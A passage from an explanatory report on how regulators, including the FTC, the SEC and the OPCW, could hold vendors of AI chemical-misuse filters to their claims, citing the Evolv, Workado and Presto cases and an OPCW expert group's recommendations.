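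The thresholds make sense for the risks lawmakers had in mind, because general capability has tended to rise with computing power, but they work badly for specialised chemistry. The drug-design system in the 2022 thought experiment was a modest program by these standards, yet it proposed 40,000 candidate molecules in an afternoon.

The laws may still affect a small vendor indirectly if it supplies a large developer. If the developer cited the vendor's filter as one of its protections against chemical misuse, the European code would require the developer to assess that protection, or California law would require it to describe the protection's effectiveness. The developer could pass this work on to the vendor by contract and demand error rates, test sets or a trial before buying the filter.

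Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies have also had trouble finding out what the American government expects, and that they objected when the administration kept its voluntary testing framework private. Desai adds that the market will have gaps if audits become too expensive for small firms.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which also covers small vendors. Under the agency's long-standing advertising policy, a seller needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the cost of testing, the harm if the claim is false and what experts in the field consider adequate. A seller that advertises a particular level of proof, such as "laboratory tests show",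 must have at least that level of proof.

The FTC can bring a case without proving that a product fails, if the seller lacked adequate evidence for a claim when it made it. Good test results a year later don't change that. The agency can also demand internal documents, which ordinary customers cannot. But the seller has to hold the evidence, not publish it, so a vendor can comply while disclosing little to outsiders.

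Two recent cases concern AI products that sort dangerous or suspect items from harmless ones. In November 2024 the FTC acted against Evolv Technologies, whose walk-through scanners screen people for weapons. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. The agency compared these claims with what it found:

| Product | What the seller claimed | What the FTC alleged |
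|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanner | Detects all weapons | Missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing |
| Evolv scanner | Ignores harmless items such as laptops | False alarm rate of 50% after officials raised the sensitivity |
| Evolv scanner | Cuts staffing costs by 70% | Schools advised to add conveyor belts and other measures |
| Workado text detector | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in independent tests |

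More than 800 schools in 40 states used Evolv's scanners, according to Government Technology. According to the complaint, the scanners detect only metal. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the complaint's conclusion that calling them weapons detectors instead of metal detectors was "solely a marketing distinction". A molecule filter's vendor could face a similar problem if it advertised detection of chemical weapons but the model detected only one biological activity that some chemical weapons have.

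In Evolv's case, both the missed knife and the false alarms were tied to the scanner's sensitivity setting. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that school officials increased the sensitivity after the missed knife, and the false alarm rate then rose to 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would stop about 500 of them every morning. Evolv later added another setting to detect more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some and might require extra staff.

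Workado's two figures are further apart but easier to explain. The FTC alleged that the company said its tool was trained on many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model worked well only on academic text. The tool may have been accurate on academic text and little better than chance on everything else. Toxicologists would call this an applicability domain problem, and a molecule filter could have it too.

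Both companies settled. Evolv agreed not to make false claims about detecting weapons, reducing false alarms or using AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. It also had to let schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. Workado agreed to claim effectiveness only when it has competent and reliable evidence, and to keep that evidence. No court decided either case on its merits, so the settlements do not bind other companies as a judgment might, but they indicate what the FTC expects. When it announced the Evolv case, the agency said that claims about technology, including AI, "need to be backed up", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC*.

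This approach is weak for chemical safeguards because regulators usually act after someone has noticed a failure. A police report can show that a scanner missed a knife, but if a filter lets through a hazardous molecule, probably nobody will know, and the customer has no reason to complain. Testing a chemical filter also requires far more than the collection of ordinary texts used to test Workado's claim.

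In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency has not accused either company of making false claims about chemical weapons, but it could obtain internal evidence about safeguards that no outside evaluator has seen.

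The inquiries also suggest how a voluntary promise might gain some legal force. The FTC has often treated a company's failure to follow its published privacy policy as deception. The White House Accord is not enforceable, but by the same logic a company could face a case if it told customers that an independent auditor had checked its chemical safeguards when the auditor had looked only at cybersecurity.

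### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares must also follow American securities law, which bans false statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also bans half-truths, where a company leaves out something needed to keep its statement from misleading. The main provision, Rule 10b-5, covers any purchase or sale of shares, including shares that are not listed on a stock exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, though carelessness can be enough under a related law on selling shares.

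The SEC has applied these rules to exaggerated claims about AI, often called "AI washing". In January 2025 it settled a case with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company whose shares had traded on Nasdaq. According to the SEC's order, the company had said its voice assistant eliminated the need for staff to take drive-through orders, although most orders still needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

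American law gives listed companies some protection from investors' lawsuits over forecasts, such as "We expect developers to adopt our filter," if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. "Our filter runs in a customer's product" is instead a statement of present fact, which is true or false when made. An outsider reading a press release about a safeguard can separate the statements of present fact from the forecasts and ask for evidence that they are true.

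A lack of published evidence does not mean that a company has broken these rules. The company may have good evidence that it keeps private, and general praise for a product is rarely specific enough to be false. The rules also protect investors, who may not care about the same facts that chemists do. For example, a filter's false alarm rate could determine whether a laboratory can use it but have no visible effect on the company's share price.

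### The chemical weapons treaty and AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most relevant expertise but the least power over AI companies. It oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds 193 member states and requires each to pass laws applying its bans to people and companies on its territory. OPCW inspectors can visit chemical plants, but Sofi points out that the organisation cannot make a private company submit its model evaluations for review or disclose its red-team findings.

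In March 2026 an expert group published a report for the OPCW, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group had 15 members from 14 member states, worked throughout 2025 and heard 26 presentations. Much of the report is about how inspectors could use AI, for example to process the declarations that states submit. The group also calls for independent verification of performance claims about AI that detects and identifies chemicals, and wants to involve the specialist laboratories that the OPCW has already designated.

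Its discussion of testing AI models for misuse is short and cautious. The group considered tools for planning how to make a molecule, some of which show users nothing of the underlying model and do little to check who the users are. It identified three possible measures for vendors: verifying users' identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose; filters that block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals; and "red-flag" evaluations before release.

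A red-flag evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that could significantly help with the most serious kinds of misuse. The idea comes from a paper on biological AI models, and the group says only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry. The group does not specify test items, a passing score or an independent tester, and in the original proposal the model's provider would do the evaluation. The report also recommends filters without explaining how to measure whether they work.

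The group went further on monitoring the market, recommending that the OPCW keep a current list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools and related chemistry software, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The list could record which vendors check their users or filter requests, and help the OPCW decide whom to approach. Inclusion would not be an endorsement. Unlike the AI laws, the list would cover companies of any size, but vendors could ignore the OPCW's advice. The OPCW would have reason to keep parts of the list private, to avoid directing misusers to the tools with the weakest safeguards.

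Another recommendation is a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. Vendors hold the query records, so authorities would need the vendors' cooperation or a legal power to obtain them.

The group also suggested that the OPCW use AI to map chemicals that resemble known weapons, including their predicted toxicity, because thousands of them may fall outside current controls. A vendor might claim that its filter can recognise such molecules without a public record. The report presents the mapping as preparation for future threats and does not propose using it to check commercial products.

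The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought the organization could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. Any such standard would be voluntary for companies unless a government wrote it into national law.
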